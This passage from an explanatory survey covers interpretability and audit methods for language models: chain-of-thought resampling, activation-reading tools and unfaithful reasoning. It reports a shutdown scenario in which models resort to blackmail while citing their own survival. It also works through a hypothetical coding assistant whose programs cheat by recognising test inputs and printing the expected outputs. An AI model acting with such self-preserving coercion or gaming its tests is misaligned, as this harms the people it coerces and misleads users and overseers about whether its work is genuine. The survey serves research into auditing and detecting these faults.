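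To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for answers with the feature and for answers without it, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of answers without much loss of accuracy. It was much less effective for sycophancy and for preferences about the writing styles of particular language models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

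Even a good description of a reward model's preferences needs testing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each proposed reason in two ways: adding the feature to the other answer should raise its score, and removing the feature from the preferred answer should lower its score. Reasons from their best explainers passed both tests 38–48% of the time across three reward models, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o. More than half of these plausible explanations failed at least one test, although some failures may come from clumsy rewriting of the answers.

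### Resampling a chain of thought

An inspector can restart a chain of thought from any sentence, much as an engine can restart a search from a chosen position, although the chain has no separate search program to replace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted chains in this way to measure which sentences matter. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

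For each sentence, the method works like this:

1. Keep everything before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
3. Let the model continue 100 times with the original sentence in place.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers using the KL divergence.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, had found larger effects for the calculations. The difference makes sense if a plan largely determines the calculation that follows, because the forced answer changes only once the model has done the calculation, even if the outcome was already likely.

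In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first moved towards an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and a leading zero doesn't count. The model's expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer misses the importance of that sentence, because the useful result came much later.

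Two other measures, based on the model's attention between sentences, correlated only modestly with resampling, at around 0.2. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, because an average chain needs about 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence.

### Testing whether a stated motive matters

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company will shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning sometimes includes statements about their own survival. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and again sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

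Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same thing again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts this took. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than for any other type of sentence. Removing them also hardly changed the final decisions (KL divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

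This is good evidence that the written statements about survival did not drive these decisions. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt and could have influenced the model without any such statement. Changing the emails would test the motive more directly.

The study also shows how to edit a chain of thought. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, and sentences taken from other chains, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself produced at that point with the same meaning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An inspector who tried only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the reasoning text doesn't matter.

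### How well do interpretability tools predict behaviour?

A correct explanation should help to predict what happens when something changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows program, tested this with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE samples a model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. A second model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

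The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The code was otherwise the same, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned such results into claims that a specific edit would change a specific behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations. The score in the table is the chance that Claude gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

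| Information available | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| With a model that describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| With a list of active features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with a second target model and with GPT-5.5 as the judge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of the tools. The outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The tool that describes activations stated the causal link explicitly for only 0.6% of the true claims. It also made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so Claude judged false claims more accurately and true claims less accurately.

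Similar tools helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden objective into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an objective stands out because it appears in the activations but has no source in the prompt. Natural mistakes usually come from something in the prompt that the judge can already see.

The study did not allow activation patching or steering, since these would come close to running the experiment that the judge had to predict, so the negative result applies to tools that only read activations. In their online summary, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, while Anthropic's safety reports use these tools on harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was hiding misbehaviour. They recommend treating causal claims from such readings as only suggestive. That seems right, because the harder questions usually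 have no answer to check against.

Activations can still contain useful information about reliability. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets the task of predicting whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. A simple probe was right 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainties are about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so only the second result is clearly better than chance.

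### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

Models often solve hard problems better with a chain of thought, so the text must help produce their answers. The chain can still omit or misstate an important cause of an answer, in which case researchers call it unfaithful.

Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, added the first few sentences of that chain, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Across the collected chains, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present.

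These chains are better described as biased reasoning than as an invented justification for an answer already chosen. The hint affected many small decisions, including whether to reconsider a step. This makes monitoring harder, because there may be no single false sentence to find.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, and it always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning described the show as a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Their examples don't establish how common such cases are.

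Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. Predictions of the target model's behaviour from the transcript scored 0.87 when the model reasoned in text first and 0.81 when it did not, although the two tests used different claims. Asking a model about itself is less promising as a special source of evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the results gave no sign that the models used private knowledge of their own workings. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to collect about 5,000 further edits with a newer model.

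### A worked audit

A hypothetical coding assistant writes 16 programs for each request, runs the user's tests on all of them and returns the one that passes the most tests. Users complain that it sometimes returns a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The developers had checked one program for each of 500 tasks and found no such cheating.

In this invented case, one task in ten is too hard for the model to solve honestly, and 1% of its programs for those tasks special-case the tests. The original check covered only about 50 hard tasks, so it had a 60% chance of finding nothing. The auditor now runs the full system on 200 hard tasks and gets these results:

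| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Record all 16 programs and their scores | About 30 returned programs special-case the tests, and each beat honest programs that failed at least one test |
| Vary the number of samples | Special-casing rises from 1% with one sample to 4% with four and 15% with 16 |
| Pick one of the 16 programs at random | 1% |
| Score programs on new inputs that the model never saw | Practically 0% |
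| Keep the old tests but use a generator that special-cases once in 10,000 programs | 0.2% |

The record shows the immediate cause of the fault: the special-casing programs win because only they pass every test. The budget curve explains why the developers' check, which used one sample instead of the product's 16, looked reassuring. The swaps confirm that the fault needs both a generator that sometimes writes such programs and a verifier that ranks them first.

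The verifier here is an ordinary test suite, so looking inside it adds little. The auditor can take a program with no hardcoded answers that fails one test, add a line that prints the expected output for that test's input, and see the score rise. If the verifier were a reward model, the same edit would still raise the score, but finding out why could take much longer.

Resampling the model's reasoning can show where the model commits to cheating. Suppose one of the recorded chains contains a sentence saying that the tests use only three inputs. If 3% of continuations sampled from just before that sentence special-case the tests, and 80% of those sampled from just after it do, the model commits to cheating at that sentence. Knowing this could help developers train the model differently or build a monitor, but it would not explain why the system returns programs that special-case the tests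 15 times as often as the model writes them.

A probe trained on ordinary outputs would probably miss the special-casing too, because 99% of the programs for hard tasks contain none. The recorded failures are better data for component-level tools.

Testing on unseen inputs is the quickest fix, but the assistant must also tell users when none of its 16 programs works. The auditor should then repeat the test with all 16 samples. If no special-casing appears in another 200 hard tasks, its true rate on such tasks is probably below 1.5%, which could still mean many bad programs in a widely used product.
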